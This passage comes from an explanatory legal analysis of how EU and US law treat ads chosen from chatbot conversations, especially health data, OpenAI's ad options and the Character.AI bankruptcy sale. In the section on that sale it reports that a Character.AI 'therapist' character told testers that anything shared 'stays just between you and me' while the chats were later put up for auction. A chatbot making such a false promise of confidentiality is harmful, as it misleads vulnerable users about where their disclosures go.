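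Consent also has to come from the person the data is about. If the memory concerned her brother's depression, the health data would be his, and she couldn't consent for him. The memories Garimella found about users' relatives would therefore be difficult to use lawfully in advertising.

### Three rulings from the EU's highest court

The user in this example named her illness, but a system could also infer it from questions about sleepless nights and antidepressant side effects. The EU Court of Justice has ruled on such inferences.

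Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. In C-184/20 (August 2022), the EU Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing special category data because it can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, an ad topic such as "sleep and mood" could be health data even though it doesn't name an illness.

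The Court's July 2023 judgment in C-252/21 concerned Meta's challenge to a German competition authority order, which told Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites without their consent. The Court held that visiting a website, such as a gay dating site, can reveal special category data, and that Article 9 protects this data whether or not it is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. A chatbot company therefore can't avoid Article 9 just by pointing out that a user might have been writing fiction.

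The Court also ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. This could be a serious problem for ChatGPT's newer memory, which combines many conversations. OpenAI would have a much better defence if it kept health information out of the data used for ads than if it included everything and let the system find what was useful.

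Meta had argued that it needed personal data to provide its service and had a legitimate interest in using the data. The Court was sceptical of the first argument, because a company can rely on a contract with its users only for processing that is objectively indispensable to performing that contract. It largely rejected the legitimate-interest argument for personalised ads, since users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data this way without their consent. A company that offers a free chatbot would have trouble arguing that its users should expect this.

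Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, received Facebook ads aimed at gay people although he had not stated his sexual orientation on his profile. He had mentioned it at a public panel discussion. In Case C-446/21 (October 2024), the EU Court of Justice held that this remark did not entitle Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered from outside apps and websites, to personalise ads.

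The ruling also bars social networks from targeting ads by combining and analysing all the personal data they obtain, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. The Court did not set a maximum number of months, so using a remark about hiking for three months may be acceptable. But a chatbot that targeted ads using every conversation since a user opened her account, and made no distinction between her depression and her taste in boots, would be hard to reconcile with the judgment.

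### Consent or pay

Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A pre-ticked box doesn't count, and withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. For health data, consent must also be explicit. If a pop-up offered "more relevant ads" without mentioning that the system might use what a user had said about an illness, clicking "yes" would probably not be valid consent to that use.

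Companies and regulators disagree most about what counts as "freely given" consent. In C-252/21, the Court said that people who refuse must still be offered an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta relied on this wording in November 2023 when it offered Europeans a choice between personalised ads and a subscription starting at €9.99 a month. This model became known as "consent or pay".

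Its defenders argue that nobody has a right to a free social network, and that the Court accepted the idea of a fee. Critics reply that most people will give up their data to avoid a monthly bill, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they want, and that privacy becomes something only better-off people can afford. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, mostly sided with the critics in April 2024. It concluded that large platforms offering only these two options will usually fail to get valid consent, and recommended a third, free option with less intrusive ads, such as contextual ones.

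The European Commission reached a similar result under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful digital companies. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million because neither of Meta's two options was an equivalent service that used less personal data. Meta later agreed to offer Europeans a clearer choice of less personalised ads from January 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the idea that the Digital Markets Act could eventually apply to ChatGPT too "no longer looks far-fetched", provided OpenAI meets the law's thresholds.

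### OpenAI's three options in Europe

OpenAI has avoided much of this dispute by letting people refuse personalised ads without paying. Its *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 24 August 2026, describes three options for people on the free plan. Go subscribers can choose between the first two.

| Option | What OpenAI can use to choose ads | Legal basis it gives | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
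| Personalised ads | Current and past chats, earlier interactions with ads, account and device details, and information from advertisers | Consent | Some privacy |
| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day and device type | Legitimate interest | Less privacy |
| No ads | Nothing | None needed | Some messages, and tools such as image generation and deep research |

The information from advertisers can include purchases a person made elsewhere. OpenAI also relies on legitimate interest to measure how people respond to ads and to report the totals to advertisers, so refusing personalisation doesn't stop either.

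The generic option is close to what the EDPB recommended to Meta, and it makes consent to personalised ads easier to defend. But the policy's entry for those ads mentions only "consent", not the explicit consent that health data require. OpenAI could fix this with a separate question about sensitive information. It could also keep such information out of its ad system, as its executive Asad Awan has said it does.

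Generic ads can also raise a legal problem, because OpenAI chooses them from the current chat. If that chat reveals an illness, legitimate interest can't justify using the health information. OpenAI's rule against ads in sensitive conversations therefore helps it obey the law as well as reassure users. But the rule makes an exception for passing references that Article 9 doesn't contain. A user who asks for recipes and mentions that her antidepressants have ruined her appetite might still get an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI could argue that it used only the part about recipes, but after C-252/21 it would need to show that its system separates the recipe request from the health information.

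Replies shaped by memory could also carry information from old conversations into ad targeting, even if the user never agreed to personalised ads. For example, if a user tells ChatGPT in March that she is feeling low, and in June it suggests a quiet weekend "since you've been feeling low", that reply could affect which ad she sees. OpenAI could prevent this by ignoring such replies when it selects ads, but its European policy doesn't make clear whether "context of the current chat" includes them.

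### When personalised ads will reach Europe

The privacy policy describes what OpenAI may do where ad personalisation "is available" and the user has agreed. This is consistent with OpenAI's help page, which says personalised ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or Switzerland. OpenAI has prepared the legal text for a product that it held back there at launch.

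OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that it would bring ads to ChatGPT in 31 European countries in late August. Its email to users, quoted in PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*, said, "To begin, ads will not be personalised." Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT ads hit Europe on Monday, but not the personalized kind* concluded that users had nothing to consent to yet. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI will ask people to opt in before it personalises ads.

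The help page still listed personalised ads as unavailable in these countries in late October 2026, so they had probably not begun there by early December. The supplement ad in the example therefore tests what OpenAI could lawfully introduce. The help page does not list the United Kingdom among these countries, although OpenAI's European policy covers it and requires consent there too.

### A ban that consent cannot lift

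The June ad might be unlawful even with a perfect consent form. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data. The ban applies even if users explicitly consent. Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising* reports that the EDPB emphasised this in draft guidelines from 2025. Companies must also comply with the GDPR, and Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025) explains that they need a valid legal basis for everything they do with personal data.

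The ban depends on what counts as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their health or interests. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that if a man says he is gay and a company uses that statement to target ads at him, the company has arguably not "evaluated" anything, so the ban may not apply. On that reading, a platform could target ads based on a user's depression if she had stated it herself.

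This gap would benefit chatbot companies, but Solarova and colleagues' answer to a similar argument about minors also applies to adults. Using an illness the user has mentioned to predict an interest in mood supplements is still profiling, because the GDPR lists predicting someone's interests as an example of profiling.

Most contextual ads fall outside the ban. In *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025*, Zard, Goga and colleagues give the example of a supplement company that advertises on YouTube videos titled "Coping with depression". The company reaches many people with depression without processing anyone's personal data. Zard and colleagues want the law to cover such ads too, because their effect on the audience is much the same.

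The comparison with YouTube also suggests that chatbot ads may not be purely contextual in the legal sense. A video is the same for everyone who watches it, whereas a chat consists largely of one person's own words. A system that reads several messages to work out what that person wants is analysing the person, even if it keeps no data afterwards. A court might therefore find that some of OpenAI's "generic" ads involve profiling. OpenAI could answer that its system analyses the request, not the person. That argument is fairly convincing for a question about mattresses but much less so for a long conversation about a divorce.

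### Whether ChatGPT counts as an online platform

Article 26(3) applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information at a user's request and spread it to the public. That definition clearly covers Instagram, but not a private conversation with a chatbot, which the public can't see.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web in response to prompts.

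So it is uncertain whether the ban applies to ChatGPT, but there are two arguments that it does. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is partly a platform because paying users can build their own versions of it, called custom GPTs, and publish them for others to find. They accept that private prompts don't meet the definition. The definition, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, also excludes public sharing that is only "a minor and purely ancillary feature" of another service. Even if custom GPTs are more than that, the ban may not cover ads in ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging.

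The other argument, made by Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, is that ad networks are themselves platforms, because they store ads for advertisers and show them to a potentially unlimited number of people. OpenAI's ad system does both. If they are right, the ban would apply to ads in ChatGPT however private the conversations are. But they call their claim about ad networks their most controversial conclusion, and the Commission had not designated any ad network as a very large platform when they wrote.

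A chatbot inside a social network is an easier case. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it were part of a social network, as Grok is. If Meta brought chat-based ads to the EU and used a conversation about depression to choose an ad on Instagram, the ban in Article 26(3) would apply even if the user had consented. The same ad inside ChatGPT might be lawful with the user's explicit consent. It is hard to see why someone who confides in ChatGPT should have less protection, and EU lawmakers could remove the difference by extending the ban to search engines.

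### What the new status requires

The designation does bring other duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing serious risks from its service, including risks to users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover the ad system. OpenAI will also have to pay for independent audits, publish a searchable collection of its ads, and give approved researchers access to data. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* puts the maximum fine at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

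Outsiders have already used a public ad collection to find likely violations. The research group AI Forensics searched the collection of the social network X and found major brands, public institutions and financial institutions apparently targeting people by political opinion, religion, sexual orientation or health. In July 2025, several campaign groups complained about X in CDT's *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025).

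ChatGPT's collection may reveal less. The advertisers on X had selected their audiences, so their choices left a record. In the June example, the supplement company might have asked only for people "planning a relaxing weekend", while OpenAI's system picked out a user with depression. The collection could show the company's choice without revealing why that user got the ad. To find out, researchers would need data on how the system uses memory, which their new right of access could provide. It is unclear how far that right extends beyond ChatGPT's search function, although Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess.

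Explanations beside individual ads can also be incomplete. Zard and colleagues describe an experiment with YouTube accounts that had opted out of personalisation. The explanations mentioned only age and general location, but the users' search terms had triggered the ads. A ChatGPT explanation would be incomplete in the same way if it mentioned "your conversation" but left out a memory that was also used to select the ad.

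### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The GDPR and Article 26(3) control which data a company uses, while other rules address manipulation itself. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, but like Article 26(3) it may not cover ChatGPT. The AI Act's bans don't depend on whether a service is a platform, and they have applied since February 2025. They cover two practices:

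- **Manipulative techniques.** An AI system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
- **Exploiting vulnerability.** An AI system may not exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in order to distort people's behaviour, or in a way that has this effect.

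Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Most ads are very unlikely to cause harm that serious. If the user spends €25 on a supplement that does nothing, she has wasted her money but probably hasn't suffered significant harm. If the ad persuades her to replace her prescribed medicine with the supplement, the harm could be severe. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary, lawful advertising shouldn't count as manipulation in itself.

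The ban on exploiting vulnerability fits memory-based ads better, because it doesn't require the company to intend the distortion. A system that learned by itself to show loans to desperate people could fall under it. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give a similar example of software that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in severe financial difficulty. Under the guidelines, temporary circumstances such as excessive debt can count as a vulnerability. Long-lasting depression might count as a disability.

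But the guidelines exclude loneliness from this ban because anyone can experience it and it isn't a specific social or economic situation. Grief would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason. Exploiting either could still break the ban on manipulative techniques, but a regulator would have to show that the company used such a technique. A clearly labelled, accurate ad for an overpriced funeral is unlikely to count as one, even if the system chose it because of a conversation about a death that morning.

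The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older consumer law, may be more useful in such cases. It bans aggressive selling, one sign of which is that a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The pressure need only be likely to lead to a purchase or other decision that the customer wouldn't otherwise have made, and significant harm isn't required. Showing that a trader knew of the misfortune is difficult, though, because the funeral company doesn't know about the death, and OpenAI could say that its software matched the ad without anyone being aware of the death.

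### Proposed changes and enforcement

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems, subject to safeguards. It would also allow some special category data to remain in an AI system if the company had tried to keep them out. That exception probably wouldn't cover the supplement ad, because a company relying on it would have to stop such data from influencing the system's output.

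A leaked earlier draft would have limited the strongest protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. That would have undone much of C-184/20 and let an ad system use many of its inferences about people's health, but the Commission left it out of its proposal. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the package before it becomes law. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and its consultation covered personalised selling that exploits people's vulnerabilities. A rule against such selling could protect grieving and lonely people more directly than the AI Act does.

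Regulators have done little about chatbot ads specifically. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for Europeans' data, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally lead a GDPR investigation. Cornelißen pointed out in August that the privacy policy gives OpenAI's own view of its legal position, which no regulator or court had yet assessed. The European Commission's designation is the most significant step so far, but the resulting duties don't start until January 2027.

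## What American law allows

Suppose the user with depression lives in the United States, where OpenAI already uses past chats to select ads. If the company's safeguards for sensitive chats failed and her March conversation helped select the June supplement ad, whether the ad was legal would depend mainly on what OpenAI had promised her and which state she lived in.

### Medical privacy law

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical information only when certain organisations hold it: health insurers, the clearing houses that process claims, most doctors and hospitals, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. A psychiatrist generally can't use a patient's diagnosis for advertising without written permission. HIPAA doesn't apply when the same patient types the diagnosis into ChatGPT, because OpenAI neither treats nor insures her. It would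 apply if OpenAI ran a chatbot for a hospital's patients as the hospital's contractor.

Congress has not passed a general privacy law. The managing director of IAPP, a privacy nonprofit, called the chance of it passing one before the end of 2026 "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). That leaves federal consumer law, which is much older than chatbots, and state laws.

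### Holding companies to their promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. This applies even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone, and a misleading promise can count even if it isn't in a contract. So a company with no legal duty to keep health information out of advertising can take on something close to one by promising customers that it will do so.

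GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, told users that it would never share their health information with advertisers. In February 2023, the FTC filed a complaint alleging that the company had shared users' medications and health conditions with Facebook, Google and the ad company Criteo, among others. In August 2019, for example, GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought drugs for conditions such as heart disease. It uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook, then targeted these people with health-related ads. GoodRx also displayed a seal that falsely suggested it complied with HIPAA.

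BetterHelp, which sells online counselling, has new customers fill in a questionnaire that asks whether they have had depression or suicidal thoughts. During sign-up, it promised to use and disclose their health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling. According to the FTC, it then gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. It also told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. The FTC says this brought in tens of thousands of paying users.

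Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty, and BetterHelp paid $7.8 million towards refunds. Both also accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. GoodRx's penalty was less than three cents for each of the 55 million people who had visited or used its services since 2017. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception alone, and it could demand a penalty from GoodRx only because the company had also broken a separate rule on reporting health data breaches. The settlement orders probably matter more than the money, because breaking one can bring a large penalty for each violation.

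GoodRx and BetterHelp sent data to other companies, whereas OpenAI chooses ads with its own system. OpenAI could therefore use the woman's depression to pick the supplement ad without breaking its promise not to show chats to advertisers.

A promise not to use data would be different. BetterHelp had promised not to disclose health data or use it for other purposes, and the FTC alleged that it broke both promises. OpenAI's closest equivalent is Asad Awan's remark on the company's podcast that sensitive chats are "never used". If OpenAI did use the March conversation, the FTC could argue that the remark was deceptive. OpenAI could reply that few users heard it and that its written ad policy makes no such promise. Awkwardly, a company that puts a clear promise in its policy takes on more legal risk than one that leaves it out.

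Companies can also break the law by changing a promise. In a February 2024 post, FTC staff warned that loosening a privacy policy through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" may be unfair or deceptive. They cited a 2004 case in which the agency charged Gateway Learning, the company behind "Hooked on Phonics", after it rewrote its policy so it could share customers' data.

This principle is relevant to Hitzig's complaint that people confided in ChatGPT before it had ads. But OpenAI announced its ads publicly and told users about the new policy, so the change was hardly surreptitious. The FTC would also need to show that the ads broke an earlier commitment. OpenAI once said it wasn't interested in putting ads into conversations, but that sounds more like a description of its plans than a promise about data.

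The FTC's strongest remedy may be to make a company destroy what it built with the data. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a 2022 order that required the weight-loss company WW and its children's app, Kurbo, to delete specified children's data and any models or algorithms built from information about children under 13. An order against the photo app Everalbum required it to delete models built from biometric data. If an ad system was trained to predict clicks from people's illnesses, a similar order could force its owner to retrain it without that data, which might cost far more than a fine of GoodRx's size.

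A coalition of state attorneys general is seeking records on OpenAI's advertising, user data and protections for minors, and New York has served the company with a subpoena, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says it is cooperating. The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers but declined to comment further, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether advertising is part of that investigation.

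### California's opt-out

State privacy laws apply whether or not a company has promised anything. Twenty-two states had passed such laws by June 2026, according to supporters of a federal bill quoted in IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Most of these laws let people opt out of targeted advertising, but their definitions of it largely exclude ads that a company chooses based on its own users' activity.

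California's Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to stop a business from "sharing" their personal information. The Act defines sharing as disclosing information to a third party for ads based on someone's activity across different businesses or services. The supplement ad meets neither part of this definition, because OpenAI didn't give the depression memory to anyone and the memory came from ChatGPT, the service the woman was using. She could therefore opt out of sharing and still get the ad. Many other states reach the same result because their definitions of targeted advertising exclude ads based on activity within a company's own websites and apps.

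The opt-out affects data that one company passes to another. When OpenAI sends hashed emails to social networks to advertise ChatGPT, that probably meets the legal definition of sharing. If a pharmacy sends OpenAI a list of customers to target, the pharmacy is doing the sharing, so a customer would have to opt out with the pharmacy. Meta's use of chatbot conversations to choose ads on Instagram probably doesn't count as sharing, because the information never leaves Meta.

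California also gives people a right to limit the use of sensitive information, which includes health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. This right applies even within a single company. Someone who uses it can restrict a business to using the information in ways an average customer would expect when asking for the service, plus a few purposes such as security. An average person who asks for weekend trip ideas probably doesn't expect the chatbot to use her depression to sell her supplements. California's regulations still allow non-personalised ads during the current interaction, as long as the business doesn't build a profile from it.

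But the right has no effect until the user exercises it, which most people will probably never do. It also doesn't cover sensitive information that a business uses without aiming to infer characteristics about someone. OpenAI could argue that this exception applies because it only matched an ad to a conversation. That argument is weak for a stored memory, because the system would be using stored information about her health to predict what she might buy.

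The Act also treats the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive, unless the business is their intended recipient. This protection probably doesn't cover messages to ChatGPT, since users address them to the chatbot itself. For example, a text to a friend about missed mortgage payments is sensitive information in California, but the same words typed to a chatbot probably aren't.

### Stricter rules on health data

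Many states, including Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut, require consent before a company processes sensitive data, even internally. If the woman lived in one of them, OpenAI would generally need her agreement before it used information about her depression for advertising.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, requires a company to get consent to collect health data for any purpose beyond providing what the customer asked for. The Act defines "collect" to include inferring or otherwise processing the data, so this requirement applies even if the data never leaves the company. Consent has to be a clear, voluntary act, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. A personalisation setting that is on by default would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

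The Act also covers health information that a company infers from other facts. If an ad system inferred from a user's questions about snacks, socks and tingling feet that they probably had diabetes, the Act would treat that inference as health data. Individuals as well as the attorney general can sue under Washington's consumer protection law.

Maryland's privacy law took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing from April 2026. It bars companies from collecting or processing sensitive data unless this is "strictly necessary" for a specific product or service that the person requested. Consent doesn't lift the ban, so in this respect Maryland is stricter than Washington. OpenAI already lets people turn off personalisation and keep using ChatGPT, which makes it hard to claim that ads based on someone's illness are strictly necessary, though the company might argue that it needs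 ads to fund free access.

But Maryland defines health data more narrowly, as data that a company *uses* to identify a person's physical or mental health status. OpenAI could say its system never labelled the woman as depressed and learned only that people with similar histories click on supplement ads. This defence would be harder in Washington, where the definition explicitly refers to inferences. Maryland residents also can't sue under the privacy law, so they depend on the state to enforce it.

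### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

Utah has written a rule that directly addresses ads chosen from a conversation. HB 452 has been in force since May 2025 and appears in the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025). It bars the supplier of a mental health chatbot from using what a person in Utah types into it for any of three purposes:

- deciding whether to show that person an ad, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself;
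- deciding which product, service or category to advertise to them;
- customising how an ad appears.

This is a very broad data-use rule. It covers everything the user types, so a remark about debt gets the same protection as a diagnosis, and it applies even if the user consents. It also covers ads outside the conversation, so a company couldn't save what the user said and use it to pick an ad in another app. Even contextual ads are illegal if the system chooses them based on the current message. A supplier can still show clearly labelled ads selected in some other way, such as showing everyone the same ad. The chatbot can also recommend a therapist.

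A separate section bars suppliers from selling or sharing what users type. A supplier may pass on health information to a contractor that helps run the chatbot, but both must then follow federal privacy and security rules as if the supplier were a health care provider or insurer. Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* identifies these as HIPAA's rules. Utah therefore applies part of HIPAA to some companies that HIPAA itself doesn't cover.

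But the law may not cover ChatGPT. To count as a mental health chatbot, it must hold conversations like the confidential ones people have with a therapist. In addition, either its supplier must present it as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a therapist, but someone who talks to it every night about their depression could reasonably believe that it helps them manage the condition.

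A court might hesitate to accept this argument because, if ChatGPT were a mental health chatbot, Utah's ban would cover everything Utah users typed into it, including requests for recipes. The law fits a dedicated therapy app much better than a general chatbot that many people also use for emotional support.

The state's consumer protection division can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation, and courts can order the supplier to give up money it earned by breaking the law. If each unlawful ad counted as one violation, the maximum fine per ad would be far more than the few cents an ad typically earns.

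The four state laws would treat the supplement ad quite differently:

| State | Could a company use a stored memory of depression to choose an ad? | Does the rule also protect a remark about debt? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, until the user limits the use of sensitive data | Generally no | State authorities |
| Washington | Only with consent | No | The attorney general and users |
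| Maryland | No, unless strictly necessary for the service | No | State authorities |
| Utah | No, if the service is a mental health chatbot | Yes | State authorities |

Only Utah's law protects information about debt, grief or loneliness as such. Washington's and Maryland's rules could apply if someone's grief had become a health condition, but they generally don't cover money worries.

### Laws and bills of 2026

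More states are adopting privacy laws. According to Quinlan, new general laws take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027, and a more expansive one takes effect in Vermont in 2028. Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware have amended their existing laws, adding limits on matters such as precise location, children's data and inferences about sensitive traits. Limits on inferences could matter a lot for chatbot ads, because a system can infer that a user is depressed and target ads accordingly without storing the word "depression". But these are general privacy rules, and none that Quinlan describes bans using a conversation to choose ads, as Utah's law does.

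The main proposal in Congress is the SECURE Data Act, which Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, introduced in April 2026. Supporters want one national standard to replace differing state laws, which are expensive for small companies to follow. Democrats and privacy advocates object that it would remove stronger state protections. Hawaii's consumer protection office also opposes the bill because it would set a ceiling on what states can do, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

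The effect of a national law on chatbot users would depend heavily on whether it let states keep stricter rules. If it did, it would add protection for people in states without a privacy law and take none away elsewhere. A law that overrode state rules could replace Washington's consent requirement or Maryland's ban with something weaker. Disagreement over this issue helped defeat earlier bills in 2022 and 2024, when lawmakers from California and other states objected to losing their own laws.

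### Wiretapping suits

Individuals have had more success with laws against eavesdropping. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967 with telephone calls in mind, bars people from secretly listening to or recording confidential communications. Victims can seek $5,000 per violation even if they lost no money, which makes the law attractive for class actions.

The best-known recent case involves Flo, a period-tracking app that asked users about pregnancy and their menstrual cycles and promised not to disclose the answers. Users claimed that Flo gave Meta, Google and the analytics company Flurry access to this information through those companies' software in the app, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Federal Jury Finds Against Meta for Collecting Data from Flo Health* (2025). Google, Flurry and Flo settled. Meta went to trial in the U.S. District Court for the Northern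 District of California and lost in August 2025.

Meta argued that nobody could prove it obtained the data intentionally, but the judge found the evidence sufficient and refused to overturn the verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Overturn Menstrual-Data Wiretapping Verdict* (2025). The users' lawyers estimated that about 1.6 million people might have a claim, Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported. At $5,000 each, that would come to $8 billion. Settlements in the case totalled $59.5 million by June 2026, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page from Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms representing the users.

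The verdict suggests that chatbot companies face a serious legal risk if they let outside trackers see conversations. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent parts of conversations to Microsoft, and a Californian who used one of them could argue that this resembles Flo's case. The result would depend on what the companies disclosed and whether users consented.

Wiretapping law is much harder to apply to the supplement ad. Flo's users were communicating with Flo, and Meta was an outsider. In a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI's own service is the intended recipient, and users know that it stores their chats. In 2013, a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed against Google for scanning Gmail messages to choose ads, but those messages were addressed to other people.

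Suits against AI companies are multiplying. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes claims over voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants. In one privacy suit, OpenAI argues that a ChatGPT user agreed to terms under which it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). That argument doesn't contradict OpenAI's promise to keep chats from advertisers, since third parties can include suppliers such as hosting companies. But it may surprise users who have read only the promise.

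Another suit, a proposed class action, comes closer to chatbot ads. It accuses the jeweller Brilliant Earth of letting Meta, Google, TikTok and OpenAI intercept shoppers' identities and purchases through tracking code on its website. Levine (2026), in *Brilliant Earth Tracking Lawsuit Names OpenAI Pixel*, reports that the site's cookie banner said its targeting cookies stored no directly personal information. These are allegations, and no court has approved the class. The case also concerns information passed from a shop to OpenAI, whereas the supplement ad depends on what a user told ChatGPT. None of these suits directly challenges a chatbot company for using its own users' messages to choose ads.

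### When a company sells its chat logs

A company's promise to keep data in-house protects users less if the company itself is for sale. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the auction included conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, location-related data, and risk scores for users the company had flagged. In tests by consumer groups, one of the service's "therapist" characters said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Users had told these characters about self-harm and eating disorders.

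Under American bankruptcy law, a judge can approve a sale of personal data even if the company's privacy policy forbids the transfer, but only after a consumer privacy ombudsman is appointed and a hearing is held on whether the sale would break other laws. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog appointed one in November.

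The opening bid was $10 million in cash from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated one day before Character.AI chose its offer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. According to Hong, the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit how it could use the data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that an earlier draft contract had left out all nine conditions that a coalition of states had set for the sale.

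Forty-two attorneys general objected in November, arguing that state law bars the sale of users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and those written by minors. California's attorney general said the company had promised not to sell users' data. Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the transaction "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that the chats would move with the platform so people could keep using their accounts.

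That distinction is reasonable because many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. Under California's privacy law, too, a company that takes over a business can receive its customers' data without this counting as a "sale", though it must tell them before using the data in ways that are materially inconsistent with earlier promises. Utah's chatbot law has no similar exception. If Character.AI's therapist characters make it a mental health chatbot, the company may have no right to sell what people in Utah typed to those characters.

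Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI now says that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. This meets one of the states' main objections, but it may not protect a teenager who registered as an adult, or the chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 15. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

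The buyer has not announced plans to use old chats for advertising. But Character.AI's privacy policy already mentions "tailored advertising", and a new owner would hold the conversations itself. If it used them to choose ads without passing them to anyone else, California's opt-out from sharing would not stop it, just as it would not stop OpenAI. Users who want to avoid that risk would have to delete their chats before the sale closes and trust the company to erase them.
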